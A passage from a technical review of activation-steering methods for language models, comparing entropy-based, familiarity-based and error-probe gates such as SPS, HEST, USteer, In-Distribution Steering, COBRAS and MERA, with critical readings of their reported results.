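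Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution from a model's activations on ten algebra questions. Their error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for probes trained on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, for the same text. The original model's activations therefore seem to contain information about the outcome beyond the text itself. The probes were tested on held-out tokens, but these apparently came from the same answers as the training tokens, so it is unclear how well the probes would work on a new question.

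### Guiding the next step

*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* presents SPS, which uses predictive entropy to decide when to steer and a set of learned directions to decide which way. SPS splits the reasoning into steps at blank lines and checks the entropy of each step's first token. If that entropy exceeds the 80th percentile of a calibration set, SPS steers the whole step.

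The directions come from 200 mathematics problems. At each uncertain transition, the model writes 32 candidates for the next step. GPT-5.6, a much larger OpenAI model, picks out good candidates, which make real progress, and bad ones, which are wrong or lead nowhere. Two human reviewers both accepted 86.5% of a sample of its labels. Each direction is a good candidate's activations minus the average activations of the bad candidates from the same point. SPS sorts these points into eight or ten groups with similar activations and keeps four to eight typical directions for each group. During inference, it finds the group closest to the current state and picks one of its directions at random, so that repeated attempts explore different paths.

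Steps that pass this hard gate then go through a soft one, which uses the rescaled strength formula from the first section. The paper sets the minimum strength to 0.5, so strength rises linearly from 0.5 at the 80th percentile of entropy to 1 at the 100th. A transition at the 90th percentile gets 0.75.

The paper tests SPS on four Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts. The "more randomness" column gives results for a method that samples more randomly at high-entropy tokens, without any steering.

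| Model | Pass@1, no steering | Pass@1, SPS | Pass@4, no steering | Pass@4, more randomness | Pass@4, SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 64.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 75.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 71.0% | 75.2% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 84.4% |

SPS had the highest average on every model, and its Pass@4 was about 3 to 5 points higher than the best competing method's. Extra randomness alone produced about 40% of the gain in Pass@4, although the method that added it also used a higher temperature at ordinary tokens. Pass@4 is useful only if a verifier can pick out the right attempt, so Pass@1 better measures whether steering improves the reasoning.

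These averages give small benchmarks a lot of weight. Three of the six are competitions with 30 problems each, while the other three have 272 to 675. For Qwen3-1.7B, SPS solved 13 more competition problems within four attempts, which accounts for about 7 points of the 8.6-point gain in average Pass@4. Across all 1,537 problems, SPS solved 52 more, a gain of 3.4 points. The paper gives no error bars, and because the model samples its answers at random, a repeat could produce noticeably different competition scores.

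Outside mathematics, the gains varied. On graduate-level science questions, Pass@4 for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 59.6% to 66.2%. On a programming test it rose from 47.3% to 50.9%, and on commonsense questions from 94.2% to 95.5%.

SPS didn't make the reasoning longer. On one competition, the average answer from Qwen3-1.7B fell from 15,899 to 15,326 tokens, and the time per problem fell from 12.58 to 12.36 seconds. Qwen3-4B also used about 3% fewer tokens. These figures leave out the one-off work of generating and labelling the candidate steps.

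### How much does the gate contribute?

The paper removes parts of SPS one at a time and measures average accuracy over all nine benchmarks. Accuracy fell in every case, but the paper gives a figure only for the largest loss, which came from shuffling the groups so that SPS drew its directions from the wrong one. Pass@4 for Qwen3-1.7B then fell by 5.04% of its value, or about 3.5 points. SPS had gained about 7 points over the unsteered model. Removing the gate lowered accuracy less than shuffling the groups did, so choosing the right direction mattered more than choosing when to steer, and the ungated version must have kept roughly half of the gain or more.

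Even the smaller loss isn't clear evidence for the gate, because the ungated run may do worse simply from being steered more. Without the gate, SPS steers every step, with a strength that still depends on entropy. If the strength equals the entropy rank, as in the simpler formula in the paper's main text, it averages about 0.5 per step. With the gate, SPS steers only a fifth of the steps, at an average strength of about 0.75, which is 0.15 per step when averaged over all steps. The ungated run would then apply more than three times as much steering in total.

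Without a gate, the rescaled formula would give negative strengths below the 60th percentile, which would push the model away from progress unless the code prevented it. The paper doesn't specify which formula the ungated run used. A matched control would steer a random fifth of the steps at the same strengths.

The test of the soft part, scaling strength by entropy, is fairer. It keeps the gate but gives every steered step the same strength, whichever of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 worked best on separate problems. Since 0.7 is close to the average of 0.75, the total amount of steering could be similar. Scaling by entropy still did better on average, but it is hard to tell by how much because the paper reports no margin or repeated runs.

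### Uncertain tokens compared with other places

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested their method, HEST, with a control that SPS lacks in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*. HEST steers individual tokens where the entropy exceeds a threshold. It uses a probe trained to rank activations by entropy, and steers towards activations that the probe associates with more confident predictions.

HEST also avoids the one-token delay of the gate for image descriptions. It discards the uncertain prediction, edits the activations and runs the token again. This requires one extra pass for each steered token, but an edit made one token late would usually act on a prediction that was no longer uncertain. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the median entropy was 1.23 at the selected tokens and 0.075 one token later.

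The table shows the results on MATH-500 when Zhang and colleagues changed the location or direction of the steering in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. All edits except those in the last row are about the same size.

| Tokens steered | Direction | Share of tokens | Corrections | Damages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | – | – | 74.2% |
| Uncertain tokens | Probe | 1.1% | 16 | 7 | 76.0% |
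| Breaks between steps | Probe | 1.4% | 5 | 7 | 73.8% |
| Every token | Probe | 100% | 20 | 21 | 74.0% |
| Uncertain tokens | Fixed vector | 1.1% | 13 | 4 | 76.0% |
| Uncertain tokens | Probe, reversed | 1.1% | 9 | 7 | 74.6% |
| Every token | Fixed vector, about five times larger | 100% | 26 | 47 | 70.0% |

Steering only the uncertain tokens kept 16 of the 20 corrections made by steering every token and avoided 14 of the 21 damages. Steering at the breaks between steps, a matched control with about as many edits, caused as many damages as steering the uncertain tokens but made only 5 corrections. In this test, entropy mainly helped to find places where steering could correct a wrong answer, not to protect right ones.

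A fixed vector did as well as the probe once the gate limited where it acted, although the probe did slightly better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reversing the direction removed most of the gain, so the improvement didn't come only from disturbing the model at uncertain moments. A direction can track uncertainty accurately and still be poor for steering. A version of the probe that used flat instead of hyperbolic space ranked entropy at least as well, but steering with it corrected 10 answers and damaged 14.

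The clearest example of the mechanism among the corrected answers is a geometry problem in which the unsteered model was uncertain which angle was the right angle, chose the wrong one and got the wrong answer. With steering at that token, it chose the correct angle and eventually reached the correct answer, despite mislabelling two sides on the way. In most of the other corrected answers, however, the first word to change affected only the phrasing. A small change in wording can apparently alter the reasoning that follows, so it is hard to tell in advance which uncertain tokens matter.

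The results across models are less impressive. HEST made 88 corrections and 63 damages in six combinations of model and test, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Two of these combinations used the same model and test questions that Zhang and colleagues had used to choose the size of the edit. The other four, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, add up to 49 corrections and 40 damages, a difference about as large as chance would typically produce.

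The results also depend on the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.69, HEST steered nearly three times the share of tokens in a typical solution, and it corrected 10 answers on MATH-500 and damaged 15. When they raised it to 1.39, HEST corrected 6 and damaged 5. On harder olympiad problems, where the model was uncertain about twice as often, HEST corrected 15 answers and damaged 23 at the original threshold. Because uncertainty is most common on difficult problems, an entropy gate steers most often on the problems where a correct derivation is easiest to disrupt.

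SPS measures uncertainty only at the start of each step, where just 8.2% of the uncertain tokens on MATH-500 were found, so it could miss many of the decisions inside a step. The poor result for step breaks in HEST may not apply to SPS, because SPS skips the more confident transitions, steers whole steps and works with models that reason at much greater length.

### Confidence as a direction

Confidence can also determine which way to steer instead of when. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, call their version USteer. It has no gate and steers every token at a fixed strength, but calculates a new direction each time. At several late layers, it uses the logit lens to find the token that the model currently favours, then computes a confidence score:

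g(z) = (w · z)² / |z|²

Here z is the activation after normalisation and w is the vector the model uses to compute the favoured token's logit. The score is high when z and w are closely aligned. USteer moves the activation a distance α in the direction that raises g fastest. This strengthens the layer's existing preference, but it can still change the output, presumably because later layers would otherwise have reversed a narrow preference.

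Liu and colleagues acknowledge that USteer can reinforce confident errors. This kind of steering may also affect whether a model reconsiders an answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that adding a confidence direction at the last token of a proposed answer influenced backtracking more reliably than rewriting the text to sound more or less confident. A model that backtracks less saves time when its first answer is right, but it has fewer chances to correct a wrong one.

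USteer nevertheless improved accuracy on all four reasoning tests, by 1.6 to 4.8 points for Llama-3.2-1B and by 0.4 to 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B. It added only 2% to 6% to the time per token. The gains are uncertain, because the 95% intervals around each accuracy extend 2 to 7 points either way. Liu and colleagues also repeated the test on commonsense questions with random sampling, five times at each of four temperatures, and USteer improved accuracy by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

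On Llama-3.2-1B, USteer gained 2.6 points over all questions, 6.7 points on the quarter where the model was least confident, and 14.4 points on the least confident 5%. It added 80 right answers across 3,023 questions, and a gate that steered only the least confident quarter would have kept about 51 of them.

A hard gate that steered only that quarter would have kept 64% of the net gain, compared with 25% for a random gate that steered as many questions. But it would also have given up about 29 right answers, because steering still had a net benefit for the questions the model was more confident about. A gate based on an informative confidence signal can therefore still do worse than fixed-strength steering if the steering does little damage that the gate could prevent.

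Liu and colleagues also compared confidence scores as guides for the steering direction. On Qwen2.5-3B, steering with the score above improved results by an average of 1.3 points across the four tests. The gain was 1.2 points with a score based on the distance to competing tokens, and 0.5 with the top token's softmax probability. The geometry of the activations may therefore be a better guide for reasoning than the output probabilities that most gates use, though each average comes from a single run per test.

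A score can provide a useful steering direction even if it predicts errors poorly. At the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the score separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 on school mathematics but only 0.52 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Yet steering along the score helped this model most on StrategyQA, by 4.8 points. That is a net gain of only 11 questions out of 229, so it could be luck. Even if the gain is real, the score would have been nearly useless for deciding which of those questions to steer.

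## Steering less on unfamiliar inputs

The model's confidence in its prediction doesn't indicate whether the steering direction suits the input. Researchers usually build a direction from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and it can have unintended effects on inputs that are very different from them. Some methods therefore measure how far an input is from those examples and limit the steering when the distance is large.

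### Undecided or unfamiliar

Research on image classifiers distinguishes ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. If a classifier trained on handwritten digits is given a mark halfway between a 1 and a 7, it splits its probability between the two, so its entropy is high. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) calls this aleatoric uncertainty. If the classifier is given a picture of a shoe, it may still be confident that the picture shows an 8, because softmax confidence doesn't reliably fall far from the training data. Softmax probabilities can therefore fail to reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data.

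*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) measured both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers trained on increasing numbers of images. With more training data, the test images fell in denser regions of the classifier's internal features, meaning they were more familiar, but the average entropy of the predictions stayed roughly the same. Density was a much better measure of unfamiliarity than entropy, but predictions based on it were less accurate and less well calibrated than ordinary softmax predictions.

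In steering, an "unfamiliar" input is usually one far from the examples used to build the direction, even if it is close to the model's own training data. For example, an arithmetic problem is far from the examples if the direction was built from questions about popular myths, but a model trained on plenty of arithmetic may still answer it correctly and confidently. In that case, the large distance is a reason to doubt that the direction will work as it did on its examples, but not a reason to expect a wrong answer.

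This explains how Obule could use Mahalanobis distance to raise the steering strength while other researchers use distance to lower it. Raising it makes sense if unfamiliar activations are a sign of error and the steering direction still works on them, but it may not. According to *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), difference-of-means steering can have little effect on unfamiliar activations, and raising the strength to compensate can damage unrelated abilities.

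### In-Distribution Steering

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, limit how far steering may move an activation. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a reason for such limits. It assumes that a model's activations lie mostly near a thin surface in the space of possible values, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further steering pushes it off that surface.

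In-Distribution Steering (IDS) sets a separate strength for each token and layer:

1. Vogels and colleagues sort prompts by whether the model already shows the wanted behaviour, and record the activations at each prompt's last token. The difference between the two means is the direction v.
2. They reduce the activations to the few dimensions along which they vary most, keeping 40% of the variance. Distances are hard to estimate from limited data in a space with thousands of dimensions.
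3. In this smaller space, they measure Mahalanobis distance D from the group that shows the wanted behaviour. The limit ε is the 95th percentile of the distances.
4. During inference, IDS chooses the largest α for which D(h + αv) ≤ ε.

Because D² is a quadratic function of α, the strength has an exact solution:

α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

Here a is the squared length of v after rescaling by the covariance, b depends on the angle between v and the line from the group's mean to h, and c is D(h)² − ε². If no strength brings the activation within the limit, the square root has no real value. IDS then uses −b/2a, the strength that brings the activation closest to the group.

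Suppose only two dimensions remain. After rescaling, the wanted group is centred on (0, 0), the limit is a circle of radius 2, and v has length 1 and points to the right.

| Activation | Distance before steering | Strength | Activation after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 1) | 3.2 | 4.73 | (1.73, 1), on the circle |
| (−5, 1) | 5.1 | 6.73 | (1.73, 1), on the circle |
| (−5, 3) | 5.8 | 5 | (0, 3), outside |
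| (−5, 30) | 30.4 | 5 | (0, 30), far outside |

In IDS, the steering strength for an unfamiliar input depends on where its activation lies. An activation further back along the steering direction gets more steering because it has further to go. One that lies off to the side gets somewhat less, but never zero, however far away it is. IDS therefore guards against overshooting but still steers unfamiliar inputs. It can also treat an unfamiliar input as familiar if it differs from a familiar one only in the dimensions that step 2 discards.

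### More control at a small cost in fluency

Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The seven datasets cover spam detection, general knowledge (MMLU, a multiple-choice test) and five behaviours, including refusal and a preference for short-term rewards. For three of the behaviours, the models also wrote free text. The control score is the improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 60% to 70% scores 0.25. If the result gets worse, the score is negative and gives the loss as a share of the original figure. These are averages over the six models, calculated from the published results:

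| Method | Control, one-token answers | Control, free text | Perplexity, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| IDS | 0.38 | 0.54 | 4.7 |

IDS changed behaviour far more than either fixed strength, and its text was only slightly less natural, as measured by perplexity. But the fixed strengths may have been too low for some behaviours. In free text, a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.06 at making models invent details and 0.05 at making them favour short-term rewards, while IDS scored 0.25 and 0.52. At making models comply with harmful requests, the fixed strength scored 0.84 and IDS 0.86, and the fixed strength had the lower perplexity (5.1 against 5.8).

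For Gemma-2 2B, Vogels and colleagues also report the average steering strength over all layers and tokens. It was 0.08 with a fixed strength of 1, and between 0.12 and 0.33 with IDS. Although IDS is meant to be cautious, it steered this model 1.5 to 4 times as much as the baseline.

One comparison happens to be close to a matched control. On harmful requests, IDS averaged 0.12, about what a fixed strength of 1.5 would average. IDS scored 0.92 and the fixed strength 0.69, so IDS distributed roughly the same amount of steering better. However, a smaller fixed strength of 1 did just as well, scoring 0.93 with lower perplexity. For the other two behaviours, a matched control would need fixed strengths of about 2.6 and 4, well above those tested.

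Keeping activations in range also did not preserve correct answers. On MMLU, the reference group is the questions that the model answered correctly, but IDS still lowered the accuracy of Qwen-2.5 7B by 49% of its original value. A fixed strength of 1.5 raised it slightly. An activation can resemble those from correctly answered questions and still lead to the wrong option.

In a further test on Gemma-2 2B, loosening the distance limit improved control slightly. The test didn't measure perplexity, so the limit's benefit to text quality is unknown.

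### A gate that can close completely

The support gate in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* does switch steering off. The paper's method, COBRAS, calculates a new direction for each activation, pulling it towards nearby wanted examples and away from unwanted ones. The gate then scales the intervention by how well those examples cover the prompt. Its score is

u(x) = −log [ Σⱼ φⱼ K(x, hⱼ⁻) · Σᵢ ψᵢ K(x, hᵢ⁺) ]

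K(x, h) = exp(−d(x, h)² / 2b)

Here hⱼ⁻ and hᵢ⁺ are the unwanted and wanted examples, and d is the angle between two activations. The constant b controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The weights φ and ψ come from fitting a "bridge" that carries the unwanted group to the wanted one. When b is very small, the nearest examples dominate, and 2b·u approaches the squared distance to the nearest unwanted example plus the squared distance to the nearest wanted one. A high score therefore means the prompt is far from at least one group.

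The score has no natural scale, so the gate compares it with scores for reference prompts held out from the evaluation. The rank r is the share of reference prompts with a lower score, and p is the chosen cutoff:

g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

With p = 0.9, any prompt up to rank 0.9 gets full strength. A prompt at rank 0.95 gets 0.05/0.10, or half strength, and one at rank 0.98 gets a fifth of full strength. A prompt with a higher score than every reference prompt gets no steering. COBRAS calculates g once, at the last token of the prompt, and uses it for the whole reply.

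The gate weakens steering on familiar inputs by a predictable amount. If their ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of g is (1 + p)/2. At p = 0.7 that is 0.85, which matches the measured average of 85.1% on TruthfulQA.

### What happens without the gate

In an ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, the paper removes the gate from COBRAS and leaves the rest unchanged. It also adds a simpler gate, based on the distance to nearby unwanted examples, to other steering methods. All directions come from TruthfulQA, and the first column of results shows the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative.

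| Method | Truthful and informative | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS, no gate | 67.6% | 0.6% | 44.4% |
| COBRAS, support gate at p = 0.7 | 63.6% | 49.5% | 61.6% |
| Difference of means, no gate | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Difference of means, simpler gate | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |

Without the gate, steering for truthfulness almost wiped out the model's ability to solve school mathematics problems. The support gate restored it and kept 84% of the gain on TruthfulQA. A random hard gate that kept the same share of that gain would have to steer 84% of all prompts, and accuracy in mathematics would be only about 8%. Familiarity is clearly an informative signal here. (The paper's main results for truthfulness, helpfulness and toxicity come from runs without the gate, so they are not evidence for it.)

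At p = 0.7, the gate kept an average of 7% of the steering strength on the mathematics prompts and none on the MMLU prompts. This test may be easy, though, because both sets of prompts contain worked examples in their own formats, so the gate could be detecting the format as well as the subject.

The gate left 50% of the steering strength on Natural Questions and 31% on TriviaQA, two sets of general-knowledge questions that use the same instructions as TruthfulQA. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 improved the TruthfulQA result from 63.6% to 66.3%, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 65.6% to 60.3%, compared with 67.1% without steering. The truthfulness direction therefore lowered accuracy even on other factual questions. A developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive can't tune p on them.

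The choice of distance matters too. Replacing angles with straight-line distances throughout COBRAS and recalibrating the gate to the same cutoff lowered accuracy in mathematics from 49.5% to 15.1%. The new gate weakened steering on the mathematics prompts much less than the original did.

The simpler gate is harder to calibrate. It finds the distance ρ to the 32nd-nearest unwanted example and sets

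g = 1 / (1 + (ρ/ρ_ref)²⁰⁰)

The exponent of 200 makes this almost a hard gate. A prompt whose distance is 1% below the reference distance ρ_ref gets 88% of the strength, and one 1% above it gets 12%. Moving ρ_ref from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of the calibration distances raised COBRAS's TruthfulQA result from 65.5% to 69.2% but cut accuracy in mathematics from 47.5% to 11.6%.

The range is narrow because the calibration distances come from complete questions and answers, while the gate measures distance at the end of the prompt, before any answer. Typical TruthfulQA prompts fall at the 96th percentile of the calibration distances, and typical mathematics prompts at the 99th. The support gate avoids this mismatch by taking its reference scores from the ends of prompts, and its results change more gradually with the cutoff.

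A familiarity gate protects unfamiliar inputs from steering, but it can't make steering work on familiar ones. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, stored facts and preferences as changes in activations and added them back only when a later conversation matched the original topic. About 98% of replies on unrelated topics stayed the same. But the models used a stored fact cleanly at most 15% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the prompt.

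### When the two signals disagree

A designer with both signals has four cases to handle:

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Model unsure | Steer | Don't steer; look up the answer or ask for clarification |
| Model confident | Steer little, unless tests show that the direction corrects confident errors | Don't steer |

The difficult case is an unfamiliar input on which the model is unsure. A gate based on entropy would steer strongly there, but changing undecided answers helps only if the steering direction makes correct answers more likely, and there is no evidence that it does on an unfamiliar input. By default, a large distance from familiar inputs should therefore be enough to turn steering off, even when entropy is high.

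Multiplying the two gates gives this result:

α = α_max · e · g

where e is the entropy as a share of its maximum and g is the support gate. If e is 0.99 and g is 0, the strength is 0. Averaging e and g would instead apply about half the maximum strength to an input that the reference examples don't cover. The two gates can also work on different timescales, with g setting a ceiling for the whole reply and e choosing the tokens within it.

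COBRAS already multiplies its support gate by a second signal, though not a confidence signal. The second signal weakens steering at tokens whose activations already point towards the wanted behaviour. Removing it lowered the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 63.6% to 34.3% but barely affected mathematics. Part of that loss came from steering harder overall, but a control matched for average step length still reached only 50.4%. Removing the support gate instead improved the TruthfulQA result but made mathematics performance collapse. Two gates multiplied together can therefore prevent different kinds of damage.

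No published study appears to test entropy and distance together in this way. Obule compared them only as alternatives. The closest method is SPS, from *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, which uses entropy to set the strength and the nearest group of calibration states to choose the direction. But SPS has no distance limit, so a state far from every group is still steered in a direction chosen by the nearest one, at the strength set by its entropy.

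SPS also gives a reason not to make the veto too strict. Its directions came from mathematics problems, yet they improved results on science and programming questions. A distance limit might have blocked some of those gains. If labelled tests show that a direction works in a new domain, the designer can add prompts from that domain to the reference set so the gate treats them as familiar.

A proper test would compare steering with no gate, with the entropy gate, with the distance gate and with both gates combined, on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Since e and g are at most 1, their product is never larger than either one, so the combined gate would need a higher α_max to steer as strongly on average as the others.

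## Predicting the error instead of reading entropy

A gate that uses both entropy and familiarity still fails when the model answers a familiar question confidently but wrongly. Low entropy keeps the steering weak, which protects confident answers even when they are wrong. This is the main objection to entropy gates.

A model can be confidently wrong about a common misconception. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TruthfulQA, which asks what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass through your digestive system, but a model may repeat the myth that watermelons grow in your stomach. Suppose it gives the myth a probability of 0.95 and the truth 0.05, and steering lowers the myth's log-odds by 4. At full strength, the myth's probability falls to 0.26 and the model changes its answer. Because the model is confident, the soft gate from the first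 section multiplies the steering strength by 0.29, and the myth's probability falls only to 0.86. Earlier, the same gate with the same numbers preserved a right answer. Entropy can't distinguish the two cases because it measures how spread out the probability is, not which answer has most of it.

The usual reply is to train a probe to predict errors and let it control the gate.

### Errors that a model repeats

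In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes and other signals detect confident errors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the original answer. The table gives each signal's AUC for separating errors from right answers, averaged over the models and datasets.

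| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, same dataset as in training | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly in the last column, since Tan and colleagues chose those errors because they were consistent. The probes did much better there, though they also lost accuracy. On the science questions, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly as models grew, while other errors became much rarer. An entropy gate would therefore miss a larger share of the errors in a larger model.

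Steering may be unable to correct some confident errors because the model never learned the fact. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, excluded these by keeping only questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the questions again after a message in a child's voice or a story about two students taking a test. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Because the prompts were designed to cause errors, these percentages don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use. Steering has a good chance of correcting these confident errors because the model can produce the right answer, but an entropy gate would skip them.

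Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made the problem worse. About a fifth of Mistral-7B's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones in several families of recent models. In one DeepSeek model, average confidence was nearly the same for both. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so entropy can't distinguish an honest refusal from a confidently stated fact.

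### The smallest shift that lowers the predicted error

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, use a probe both to decide when to steer and to supply the direction. They call their method mechanistic error reduction with abstention (MERA) and test it on questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The error is 1 minus the probability of the right answer, after rescaling the probabilities of the possible answers to sum to 1. If a model gives "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.1, and "no" is right, the error is 0.75.

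At each layer, a linear probe with weights w predicts this error from the activation h:

p̂(h) = w · h

MERA then looks for the smallest shift v that brings the predicted error down to a threshold α (which is not the steering strength here):

minimise |v|² subject to w · (h + v) ≤ α

The solution takes three steps:

1. If w · h is already at or below α, the smallest shift is zero.
2. Otherwise, v must lie along w. Any part of v at right angles to w would make the shift longer without changing the predicted error. So v = λw for some number λ.
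3. The smallest shift only just reaches the threshold, so w · h + λ|w|² = α.

Solving for λ gives the shift whenever w · h is above α:

v = ((α − w · h) / |w|²) w

For example, let w be (0.3, 0.4) and h be (1, 1). The predicted error is 0.7, and |w|² is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.4, λ is −1.2 and v is (−0.36, −0.48), which lowers the predicted error to exactly 0.4. Had the predicted error been 0.5, the shift would have been a third as long. The gate therefore switches on at the threshold and strengthens the steering in proportion to the excess. (The paper also prints a one-line formula for λ with the wrong sign, which gives zero exactly when steering is needed.)

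MERA repeats this at every layer and token, although it trains each probe on activations from a single token position. In the paper's ablation, steering at all of them worked better than steering only the best layer or only the generated tokens.

The shift always brings the probe's predicted error within the target at that layer, but it may not correct the answer. Suppose a probe predicts errors mainly from the subject of a question. Moving the activation along w would then make the question look like one from an easier subject, without giving the model the missing fact. MERA therefore needs a separate check against real answers.

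### Calibration and what the guarantee assumes

For that check, Hedström and colleagues set aside 210 to 250 labelled questions per task. MERA tries ten thresholds between 0 and 1 and measures how much each one changes accuracy. A threshold passes only if the gain exceeds the margin

b = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2N )

where K is the number of thresholds, N is the number of questions and δ is the accepted risk of error. With K = 10, N = 250 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.123, so steering must add at least 31 right answers out of 250. MERA uses the passing threshold with the largest gain. If none passes, it abstains, which means that it leaves the model unsteered on the whole task.

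The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent measurements is likely to be from the true average. Dividing δ among the ten thresholds allows for the chance that one of them looks good by luck. The paper concludes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, MERA either truly improves accuracy or abstains. This depends on several conditions:

- The calibration questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions the model will face later. The guarantee no longer holds if the questions change.
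- The labels are correct, and the calibration questions played no part in training the probes.
- Only average accuracy on the calibrated task counts. MERA may still damage some right answers if it corrects more wrong ones. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that it may also harm the model's performance on other tasks.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes each measurement lies between 0 and 1, but steering can change a question's score by −1, 0 or 1. That range is twice as wide, so the margin must be twice as large, about 25 points. The published margin is still cautious in practice. If steering changed a fifth of the answers with no real net benefit, a chance gain of 12 points would be more than four standard deviations above zero.

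The opposite problem is more likely, because the rule rejects modest improvements. Detecting a 3-point gain would take more than 4,000 calibration questions, even with the published margin.

The experiments don't seem to have followed the rule exactly. On one task, an instruction-tuned Gemma model was already 90% accurate, which leaves no room for a 12-point gain. MERA should almost certainly have abstained, yet the paper reports that it steered and gained 2 points.

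### Gains over fixed strength

Hedström and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The tasks were detecting spam in text messages, answering yes-or-no questions about financial headlines, judging the sentiment of financial text, and answering high-school and professional questions from MMLU. They read each model's answer both from the probabilities at the end of the prompt and from the first valid answer in the text it generated.

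The table below covers four of the tasks, which gives 48 combinations of task, model and way of reading the answer. It leaves out the professional questions, for which the paper prints identical results for two of the baselines. As with In-Distribution Steering, the score expresses a gain as a share of the possible gain, or a loss as a share of the original accuracy.

| Direction | Strength | Average score | Combinations improved | Combinations worsened |
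|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error probe | Fixed | 0.01 | 17 | 7 |
| Error probe | MERA | 0.22 | 22 | 2 |
| Difference of means | Fixed | −0.01 | 13 | 21 |
| Difference of means | MERA | 0.09 | 14 | 0 |
| Classifier of right and wrong answers | Fixed | −0.09 | 15 | 19 |
| Classifier of right and wrong answers | MERA | 0.02 | 6 | 0 |

MERA did better with all three directions, and its two losses amount to about one question each. (A second table in the paper, which gives raw changes in accuracy, lists a few losses of 1 to 8 points where the first shows no change.) MERA probably does so little harm largely because it abstains unless it has measured a large gain.

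However, the fixed-strength baselines were weak. Hedström and colleagues did not tune the strength, and they applied the difference of means at only one layer, while MERA steered every layer and its threshold could be chosen from ten candidates. A matched control would use a fixed strength chosen on the same calibration questions, with the same option to abstain.

The largest gains may also come from models simply giving the most common label. On the yes-or-no questions, MERA brought all six models to between 66% and 70% accuracy when the answer was read at the end of the prompt, and always answering "no" would score about 67.5%. On spam, three models that started between 11% and 36% rose to 88% or 89%, and always giving the more common label would score about 86%. The raw Gemma model's accuracy on sentiment rose from 12% to 55%, the same score it would get by always giving the most common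 label.

These models had apparently been favouring the rarer label, and MERA may have done little more than reverse that preference. Adding a constant to one label's logit could have done the same without a probe. MERA clearly did more than this in two cases. The instruction-tuned Qwen model rose from 7% to 72% on sentiment, and the instruction-tuned Llama model rose from 20% to 46% on high-school questions, where the most common answer is right 31% of the time. Hedström and colleagues suggest calibrating on the F1 score instead of accuracy, which would give less credit for always choosing the common label.

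### Correcting the confidence, not the answer

An error probe can also make a model express doubt about an answer it has already given. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, had two small models solve mathematics problems and end each reply with "yes" or "no" to show whether they were confident. Qwen3-4B ended 97.5% of its replies with "yes".

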